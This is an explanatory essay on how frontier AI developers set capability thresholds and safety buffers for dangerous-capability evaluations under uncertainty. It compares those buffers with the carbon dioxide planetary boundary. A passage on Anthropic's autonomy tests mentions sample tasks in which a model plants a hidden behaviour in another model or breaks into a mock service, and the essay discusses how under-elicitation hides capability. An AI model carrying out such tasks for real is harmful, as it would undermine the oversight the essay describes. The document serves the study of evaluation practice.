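# Setting capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies when the true limits are unknown

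## What a capability threshold is and why its position is uncertain

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are published documents that list the capabilities a company considers dangerous and the steps it will take when one of its models has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023. By June 2025, more than a dozen companies had such policies, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

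Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one such threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. Anthropic explained in an earlier version of the policy that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and that the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

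Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain at least the protections it calls ASL-3. Classifiers, which are separate machine learning models, screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material, though trusted users can get exemptions. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. The model can stay on the market with these protections in place. The Forum describes a further decision after the threshold, about whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough for the developer to deploy the model or train it further.

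In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to assess whether a model has breached them or is close to doing so, and to explain how they chose them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that have now signed. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

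Companies do not consistently meet the duty to explain how they set their thresholds. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a review of company policies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute faulted OpenAI for not disclosing how it had defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" and left the details out of its policy.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

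The Seoul text leaves companies free to choose what they measure. One option is a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Whether that ability leads to harm depends on who has access to the system and what they do with it.

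A risk threshold limits the harm itself by setting a maximum acceptable probability for harm of a given severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can check whether aircraft meet it because engineers have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and they also have to allow for new kinds of failure and for people who try to cause failures.

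A compute threshold sets a limit on the computation used to train a model. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training computation is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a small model can be dangerous even when a larger one is harmless. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about much else but widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

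Companies mostly use capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. But somebody still has to judge how much help to a would-be attacker would make the risk too great, and a developer can publish the threshold without publishing that judgement. The developer could instead estimate the expected harm first and derive the threshold from that, but this requires risk estimates, which are in short supply.

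### Three unknowns

The true limit is the level of capability at which risk would become unacceptable under existing safeguards. Nobody can observe it directly, and a developer trying to set a threshold near it lacks three pieces of information.

The position of a capability threshold is uncertain partly because developers don't know at what level of capability serious harm begins. Even if a developer could measure without error how much a model helps a novice, it would still have to know how much help turns a person who would have failed into one who succeeds. Making and using a weapon takes many steps, and a model might give excellent help with most of them while the attempt fails at a step that requires practised manual skill. Researchers can measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, but they do so on harmless stand-ins for the real task.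 How well those results predict success in a real attack remains a matter of judgement.

A model's true capability is also uncertain, because test scores depend partly on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to make a model show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but errors from weak elicitation always make a model look safer than it is.

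High scores are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. In the current policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

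The remaining unknown is how much capability will increase before the next test. Developers keep training their models and users keep finding better tools and prompts, so a result starts to go out of date as soon as testers record it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the biology question and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, but this also allowed more time for capability to increase between tests.

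Better tests would reduce the uncertainty about how capable a model is, but not the uncertainty about what level of capability leads to harm.

### A limit that is partly chosen

The true limit depends partly on defences, so it is not a fixed point that enough research will eventually find. If a country can detect an outbreak early and distribute vaccines quickly, the same model does less damage there, and the limit is higher. The Forum accordingly lists "societal resilience" among the factors in a decision to deploy, along with the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards.

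The position of a threshold also depends on who the attacker is. The threshold described above is for people with basic training, but in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A trained scientist has little use for introductory help but may gain a lot from advanced help, so the same model can be past the limit for one group and short of it for another. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for well-funded teams developing novel weapons, which a model reaches when it can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

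The limit also depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which experiments can't determine. The Forum, though it represents the developers, concedes that the final decision requires public debate and suitable governance.

To measure how much risk a model adds, a developer has to choose a baseline, which can be a fixed date, such as the world of 2023, or whatever is already on the market. A fixed baseline is clear, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raises the risk by 2 percent over what is already available, no single release looks serious, but after twenty releases the risk is almost 49 percent higher than at the start.

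### False alarms and misses

Because the true limit is uncertain and the tests are noisy, a developer will sometimes act when it does not need to (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to act when it should (a miss). Which error is more common depends on the trigger, the test result that makes the developer act.

Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100 and the true limit is a true ability of 70. A model's scores vary around its true ability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of them fall within 5 points of its true ability. One model has a true ability of 65, which is below the limit, and another has a true ability of 75, which is past it. The developer sees only one score for each model and acts if that score reaches the trigger.

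| Trigger | False alarm (model at 65) | Miss (model at 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2% | 50% |
| 70 | 16% | 16% |
| 65 | 50% | 2% |
| 60 | 84% | 0.1% |

Moving the trigger makes one error less likely and the other more likely. A trigger set exactly at the limit misses the dangerous model about one time in six. Lowering it to 65 cuts the misses to about one in forty-four, but causes a false alarm over the safe model half the time. This deliberate distance between the trigger and the capability threshold (which here coincides with the true limit) is called a safety buffer. Only a better test reduces both errors at once. With the noise halved and the trigger at 70, each error rate falls to about 2 percent.

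How low the trigger should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the developer is equally likely to face either model, a trigger of 65 is better than one of 70 when a miss is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering it to 60 is better only if a miss is about 16 times as harmful. That ratio may seem modest for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, but each further step down reduces misses by a smaller amount.

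If weak elicitation means that testers draw out 5 points less than each model can do, the model at 75 scores 70 on average, and a trigger of 70 misses it half the time. Lowering the trigger by 5 points would restore the original error rates, but the developer usually does not know the size of the shortfall. Models can also improve between tests. A model at 65 that gains 6 points from better tools before the next round will pass the limit unobserved, so an alarm that was false on the day of the test would have been a useful warning.

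The example is also easier than real cases because it assumes that the limit is known to be 70. Without that figure, a developer cannot fill in either column of the table, and experience does not readily provide it. A company that adds safeguards and then sees no attack cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or there was never any danger.

False alarms also harm people, though the harm is less visible. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) in fields such as virology and toxicology. Those false positives were errors about particular requests and do not show that Anthropic had set a capability threshold too low, but they indicate what researchers lose when a company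 applies strict safeguards to a model that does not need them.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a well-known rule for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of grave or permanent environmental harm may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. States are to apply this approach widely, according to their capabilities.

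The wording is more cautious than the principle's reputation suggests. It rules out one excuse for delay, and only where the threat is serious or irreversible and the measure is cost-effective. It does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. AI developers have sometimes gone further. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not tell whether the model had passed a threshold. This is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having passed a threshold because it cannot show otherwise.

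The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that precaution carries its own risks. A regulator that demands long trials for new drugs protects patients from harmful ones but also delays good ones, and some people will die waiting for them. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both long trials and short ones. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The objection applies fairly readily to AI. The biological knowledge that could help an attacker also helps in drug discovery, and Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

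One reply is to reserve the precautionary principle for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself favours a version of this for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), set out three conditions that must hold for it to be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about the gains they give up, and the alternatives carry outcomes they cannot accept. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

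The biological threshold meets most of these conditions fairly well, since probabilities are unreliable and the worst outcome is a catastrophe. People will disagree about the condition on forgone gains, and whether it is met depends on the precaution. Anthropic reported that it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and a company can loosen a filter later if it proves too strict. Halting development would sacrifice far more, possibly including medical advances that would prevent deaths on a large scale, so justifying it takes more than the mere possibility of disaster.

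Gardiner's conditions can justify placing a trigger below the threshold, but they do not determine how far below. In the example above, the choice between 65 and 60 depended on whether a miss is more or less than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A principle meant for cases without reliable probabilities does not provide such a ratio.

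## Early safety buffers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic gave a figure for how far below the dangerous level of capability a trigger should be set. Developers train models in large steps and serious tests take a long time, so Anthropic worried that a company trying to stop just short of a threshold could pass it before finding out. It planned to test at fixed intervals and to set the trigger low enough that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between tests.

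### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured both the interval and the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation it would take to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in methods. If a company trains a new model with the same amount of computation as its last one, but uses a method that is twice as efficient, the effective compute doubles. Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from a model's performance, for example from cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training.

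Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic meant the trigger to lie sixfold below the level of concern.

If the trigger is at 1 on this scale and the level of concern is at 6, a model just below 1 passes the test and training continues. By the next test its effective compute can be almost 4, only a factor of about 1.5 (6 divided by 4) below the level of concern. That margin has to cover every other error, including weak elicitation, noisy scores and a misplaced trigger. It also has to cover growth during the tests, because Anthropic intended to keep training while they ran, and a 50 percent rise in effective compute would use up the whole margin.

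The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that pace, a factor of six corresponds to about six months of progress, and a factor of 1.5 to about six weeks. The 2023 policy raised the possibility of testing more dangerous models more often, at every doubling of effective compute, which would have left a factor of 3.

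If a model reached the trigger before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the level of concern, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers, but it expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model from existing ones.

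### How much a model can improve after training

Whether a factor of 1.5 was enough depends largely on how much people can improve a model after its main training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023), collected estimates for techniques such as better prompting, teaching a model to use a web browser, and generating many answers and selecting the best. It compared the techniques by how much extra training computation would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of them improved scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

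Most of these gains should not count against the factor of 1.5, even though they are much larger. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testers to use the best techniques they knew of, and it treated a model as dangerous if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the training cost. The test score already reflects any technique the testers applied, so the buffer only has to cover techniques that they missed or that someone invents later. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on a mathematics benchmark may not carry over to making a weapon.

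A newer estimate is more useful here because it is a rate. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after training contribute about a threefold gain each year. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, suggested in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that this might be too high. If Anthropic's estimate is right, three months of progress bring a gain of 1.3 times, and six months bring 1.7 times. The table adds these gains to the worst case under the 2023 rules.

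| Situation | Effective compute (trigger at 1) | Distance to the level of concern (at 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model just below the trigger | 1 | factor of 6 |
| After a fourfold rise | 4 | factor of 1.5 |
| After a fourfold rise and three months of better tools | 5.3 | factor of 1.1 |
| After a fourfold rise and six months of better tools | 6.9 | already past it |
| After a fourfold rise, with a fivefold technique that testers missed | 20 | already past it |

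So the buffer could absorb three months of ordinary progress in tools, leaving about 14 percent for everything else. It could not also absorb a large mistake in elicitation. A technique that added a factor of five would use up nearly all of the sixfold buffer, even if training stopped on the day of the test. Progress is also uneven, and an annual average hides sudden jumps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and this kind of training brought a sudden jump in mathematics and programming scores.

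After testing Claude 3 Opus under the policy in 2024, Anthropic conceded in its evaluation report, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". Its prompting was probably far from the best available, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its method of removing the model's refusals may have damaged the abilities it was trying to measure. Anthropic's teams guessed that with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, the model would have a roughly 30 percent chance of reaching the autonomy trigger, although they expected to change the tests before then.

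An Anthropic employee later argued in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post that the shortfall had done no harm, because the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. Stein-Perlman agreed that the risk of crossing a threshold was low. But the model's weakness doesn't show that a sixfold buffer would have been enough for a model close to the trigger, which is the case the buffer was for.

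### Whether the trigger was where it was meant to be

This arithmetic assumes that the trigger was sixfold below the level of concern. Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for that distance, and it gave no measurement to show that its tests achieved it. Such a measurement would be hard to make because a developer would need to know what test score a model at the level of concern would get, and no such model existed. The developer could test a series of smaller models and extend the trend, but that works only if ability rises smoothly with effective compute.

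A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving smoothly, but that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to replace a test that had triggered too early, which it defined as a buffer larger than sixfold. There was no way to measure the buffer, so anyone applying this definition had to rely on judgement.

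Anthropic's policy was unclear about whether a model that passed 50 percent of its autonomy tasks would have reached the dangerous level or would still be some way below it. Anthropic had written five sample tasks to test whether a model was acquiring the abilities it would need to copy itself and survive without human help. Each would take a human expert between two and eight hours. In one, the model had to add a hidden behaviour to another language model, and in another it had to break into a mock version of Anthropic's own service. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, since developers can usually improve on that rate easily. Anthropic defined the dangerous level as passing 50 percent of the tasks in the main text, but wrote in the appendix that it had chosen a "conservative" 50 percent to create the safety buffer, which implies that the dangerous level was higher.

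The evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus used the second reading. It called 50 percent on the five tasks a "yellow line", meaning a warning score. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had turned a limit into a warning without amending its policy. The Anthropic employee replied that a yellow line was the company's term for the score beyond which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the "red line", the capability threshold itself. Another participant suggested that the text could be read without contradiction if the limit was success on half of all tasks of this kind and the five tasks were a sample. Stein-Perlman accepted this and withdrew the criticism.

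The same participant pointed out that this reading makes the five tasks a poor early warning. A model has to pass three of the five to score at least 50 percent. If a model can do half of all such tasks, and the five are a random sample, it will pass fewer than three about half the time. A model that can do 60 percent of them, and so is past the limit, will fall short of the trigger about 32 percent of the time. The generous pass mark of one success in ten restores some of the buffer, but Anthropic never published how much effective compute that represented.

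Claude 3 Opus did not reach the score, so the ambiguity had no practical effect. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that autonomy at this level did not require ASL-3 protections and made it a checkpoint for further testing. By that later judgement, a model that reached the original trigger would have set off a false alarm.

### The "sufficiently far below" rule

The October 2024 policy dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed. The policy kept the fourfold interval but extended the period of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation allowed before a full assessment from three months to six. By the estimate in the table above, the old buffer would have been too small for the longer period.

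The change followed a review of the policy's first year. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had used different autonomy tasks from the placeholders in the policy. It concluded that it needed more flexibility because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger far too early, and the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one in advance was impractical.

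In place of a number, Anthropic committed to showing that a model was "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold. Its staff had to make a case in four parts. First, they had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and argue that they had not missed an important one. Second, they had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Third, they had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills. Fourth, they had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

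The forecast replaced the old buffer. Anthropic had to be able to conclude that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. The forecast covered what a moderately well-resourced group could do to a stolen model in the months after testing, though Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could choose to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

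If staff could not show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed it. This put the burden of proof on the company, which the 2023 rules had done only in part. The 2023 rules let a model go ahead if it scored below the trigger, even if the trigger was badly placed, while under the 2024 rules a low score was not enough if the test was weak. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long period unable to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule it out, and that it would apply the stronger safeguards anyway. This precautionary classification amounts to a buffer whose size depends on how much the company doesn't know.

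Outsiders no longer had a figure to check. The policy does not define "sufficiently far", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision before they inform the board. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman accepted that it is hard to fix safeguards in advance, but thought that such a flexible policy needed strong outside auditing. He also noted that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, but did not define "routinely". If it checked after five and a half months and next after seven and a half, a full assessment could begin six weeks late. He thought six months was acceptable for the models of 2024 but expected to be less comfortable with it as models became more dangerous.

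Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, so it gave outsiders only the appearance of a check, and dropping it was more honest than keeping it. But Anthropic could have published numerical forecasts, as its teams had done for Claude 3 Opus, and compared them with the results of the next round. Over several rounds, this would have shown how far off its estimates tended to be, which anyone choosing the size of a buffer would need to know.

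The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month rules and the duty to show sufficient distance. That duty first led to stronger safeguards the same month, for Claude Opus 4. The two timing rules also appear in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the safety documentation for the next Opus model, and remained in force until the company rewrote its policy in February 2026.

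### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute interval between tests was as large as Anthropic's whole buffer. If Google DeepMind's buffer had also been sixfold, a model just below the trigger at one test could have reached the level of concern by the next, leaving no margin for other errors. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but did not specify its size.

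Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. According to the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. It sets an alert threshold, its name for a trigger, below each critical level. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company described the purpose of the alert threshold as flagging that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of "early warning evaluations".

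This definition ties the buffer to the testing schedule. If models improve faster, they cross the same buffer sooner, so the company has to test more often or lower the alert threshold. Google DeepMind said it might do either if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. This is sensible because a developer can observe the rate of progress much more easily than the true limit. But the company did not commit to a specific rate that would require a change. To allow for gains after training, it tries to test models with scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build.

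Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert, for cyberattacks, in spring 2025. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. By November 2025, Google DeepMind was publishing separate safety reports on its main models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers both domains, as well as machine learning research and harmful manipulation.

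Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google DeepMind ran additional cyber tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors technology companies' terms and policies. ConductAtlas reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that safeguards stayed active for cyberattacks and weapons.

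None of these alerts stopped a release. The trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter than an alert threshold because it required the company to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind considers a model that stays below the alert threshold acceptably safe in that domain, so a capability that the evaluation misses might not be investigated further.

The run of cyber alerts is hard to interpret. An alert is supposed to mean that a model could reach the critical level before the next round of tests, yet three successive Pro models reached the alert threshold and the company judged each to be below the critical level. The alert threshold may be very cautious, in which case the early alerts were wrong about timing but still gave the company time to prepare safeguards. The company may also have moved the critical level. When it introduced version 3.0 of the framework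 in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to focus on the most serious threats. A developer can enlarge a buffer by lowering the alert threshold or raising the critical level, but only lowering the alert threshold makes it act sooner. Because Google DeepMind has not published the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

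An alert threshold doesn't show how far past it a model is, so once a model passes it, the company needs harder tests or expert judgement to tell whether the model has only just reached it or is about to reach the critical level. In the 2025 update, Google DeepMind explained that it supplements its early warning tests with broader assessments, which end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

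The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains, which the company monitors alongside the critical levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

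## The carbon dioxide boundary: placing a limit below an unknown threshold

A group of 29 environmental scientists, led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, faced a similar problem in 2009. Unlike Google DeepMind, they published both ends of the range in which they thought the danger began, and explained why they placed a limit at the lower end. They wanted to keep the Earth close to its condition in the Holocene, the relatively stable period of roughly 10,000 years in which farming and complex societies developed. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) identified nine processes that people are disturbing, including climate change, the loss of species and the thinning of the ozone layer, and proposed numerical limits, called planetary boundaries, for seven of them.

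Researchers published major updates in 2015 and 2023. The second, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023), found that people had crossed six of the nine boundaries. The Planetary Health Check, an annual report on the boundaries, counted seven in 2025.

### From a process to a number

Rockström and colleagues use "threshold" for the point at which a natural system changes abruptly, such as the carbon dioxide concentration at which a large ice sheet starts to disappear. This true limit exists whether or not anyone has found it. A boundary is a value that people choose at a safe distance from the threshold. In these terms, a capability threshold in an AI policy is a boundary, because a company chooses it.

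Setting a boundary takes four steps. First, the scientists choose a process whose disruption would cause unacceptable change. Second, they choose a control variable, the measurable quantity on which to place the limit, looking for one that tracks the process reliably and has good data. Third, they estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range within which the threshold probably lies. Fourth, they place the boundary at the lower end of that zone, where current knowledge suggests that the chance of crossing the threshold is very low. This margin allows for error and gives societies time to react, as Carbon Brief's *Scientists issue stark warning as Earth passes into danger zone* explained.

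For climate change, Rockström and colleagues chose two control variables. They wanted to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air below 350 parts per million (ppm) and to limit radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times, to 1 watt per square metre. Forcing is the more fundamental measure because it includes the effects of all greenhouse gases and of aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the planet. Carbon dioxide could be used as a proxy for forcing in 2009 because the cooling from aerosols roughly cancelled the warming from the other gases. Rockström (2009), in *Supplementary Information*, called this relationship "fortuitous" and warned that it might not last.

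By 2015 the two measures indicated different levels of danger. A table from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) listed carbon dioxide at 396.5 ppm, inside its zone of uncertainty of 350 to 450, so by that measure the danger was uncertain. Forcing was listed at 2.3 watts, well above the top of its zone at 1.5, which meant the danger was probably high. The forcing estimate was rough, however, and the true value could have been as low as 1.1.

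### The evidence for 350 parts per million

The zone of uncertainty for carbon dioxide came mainly from the history of the polar ice sheets. In 2008, the climate scientist James Hansen, one of the 29 authors, and other colleagues reconstructed carbon dioxide and temperature over the past 65 million years. They concluded that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore took 350 to 550 ppm as the zone in which rising carbon dioxide might eventually melt some of the large ice sheets, and set the boundary at 350.

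How safe this is depends on what "give or take 100" means. If it is one standard deviation of a bell curve, there is a 16 percent chance that the true limit is below 350. If the range covers 95 percent of the possibilities, the chance is 2.5 percent. The group gave no such probability. According to Rockström's supplement, reliable probability distributions are hard to construct for changes on this scale.

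The formation of ice sheets is also an imperfect guide to their loss. An existing ice sheet reflects sunlight and keeps its surface high and cold, so it may survive at carbon dioxide concentrations too high for it to have formed. According to Rockström's supplement, scientists had not agreed on the size of this effect. If it is large, the true limit is higher than the evidence from formation suggests.

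A second argument for 350 concerned climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In most models it is about 3°C, with a probable range of 2 to 4.5°C. These models include fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and sea ice, but not slow ones, such as shrinking ice sheets and changes in vegetation. Hansen's group included the slow feedbacks and estimated about 6°C, with a range of 4 to 8°C.

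The choice between these figures makes a large difference. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of warming, so if the sensitivity is S and the pre-industrial concentration was 278 ppm, warming eventually reaches 2°C at a concentration of 278 × 2^(2/S) ppm.

| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Concentration that eventually brings 2°C |
|---|---|
| 2°C | 556 ppm |
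| 3°C | 441 ppm |
| 4.5°C | 378 ppm |
| 6°C | 350 ppm |
| 8°C | 331 ppm |

If climate sensitivity is 6°C, limiting long-term warming to 2°C means holding carbon dioxide at 350 ppm, the same as the boundary. At a sensitivity of 3°C the limit is about 90 ppm higher, and at 8°C it is below the boundary. Rockström and colleagues chose their boundary to avoid abrupt changes such as the loss of ice sheets, rather than deriving it from the 2°C target that governments were then discussing. They noted that it would very probably keep warming below 2°C as well. But setting a concentration limit to control long-term warming requires a figure for sensitivity, which scientists did not know well.

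The remaining evidence came from changes already under way in 2009, when the concentration was 387 ppm. Arctic summer sea ice was retreating rapidly, Greenland was losing about 150 billion tonnes of ice a year and West Antarctica about 100 billion, and sea levels were rising faster than before. These observations show that the climate was leaving its Holocene range, but ice sheets respond too slowly for them to show whether an ice sheet's threshold is nearer to 350 or 450 ppm. The concentration passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s, according to Population Connection's *We've breached six of nine planetary boundaries*, and the full consequences may take centuries to appear.

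### Why the zone narrowed in 2015

The 2015 update kept the boundary at 350 ppm but lowered the top of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm, judging that the evidence had become strong enough to count anything above 450 as high risk. It cited assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and changes observed at about 397 ppm, including longer and more intense heatwaves, more heavy rain in many regions and faster loss of polar ice.

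Most of this evidence is of a different kind from the evidence used to set the original zone. The figure of 550 came from an estimate of when ice sheets form. Heatwaves and heavy rain are harmful, but they tend to worsen gradually and do not show where an ice sheet's threshold lies. They support a lower limit only if the zone represents the general growth of climate damage as well as the risk of crossing one threshold.

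Between 2009 and 2015, narrowing the zone changed the assessment far more than the rise in carbon dioxide did. In 2009 the concentration was 37 ppm into a zone 200 ppm wide, or about 19 percent of the way through. In 2015 it was 47 ppm into a zone 100 ppm wide, or 47 percent. If the zone had stayed 200 ppm wide, the 2015 figure would have been about 24 percent. *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary* reports that the concentration had reached 423 ppm by 2025, which is 73 percent of the way through the narrower zone.

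The boundary did not move in 2015, because the scientists had placed it at the lower end of the zone and the new evidence concerned the upper end. Because they also published the zone, outsiders could see that the scientists had become more worried, and by how much, which the boundary alone would not have shown. An AI developer could likewise publish the range of test scores within which it thinks serious danger begins, along with the score at which it will act.

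### What the scientists measured and what they chose

Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air very precisely. Past concentrations and ice cover are harder to estimate. Where the threshold lies is also a scientific question, though nobody can answer it exactly. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged that the rest is a matter of judgement. Somebody has to decide which changes are unacceptable and how far ahead to look, and the group chose a period short enough to influence today's decisions but long enough to protect many generations. The boundary's position then depends on how much risk "the global community is willing to take", how long people are prepared to exceed the boundary, and how well societies could cope with the consequences.

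No vote or survey had established how much risk the global community would take, so the scientists decided for themselves. *A safe operating space for humanity*, Rockström's summary in *Nature*, describes their approach as "conservative" and "risk-averse".

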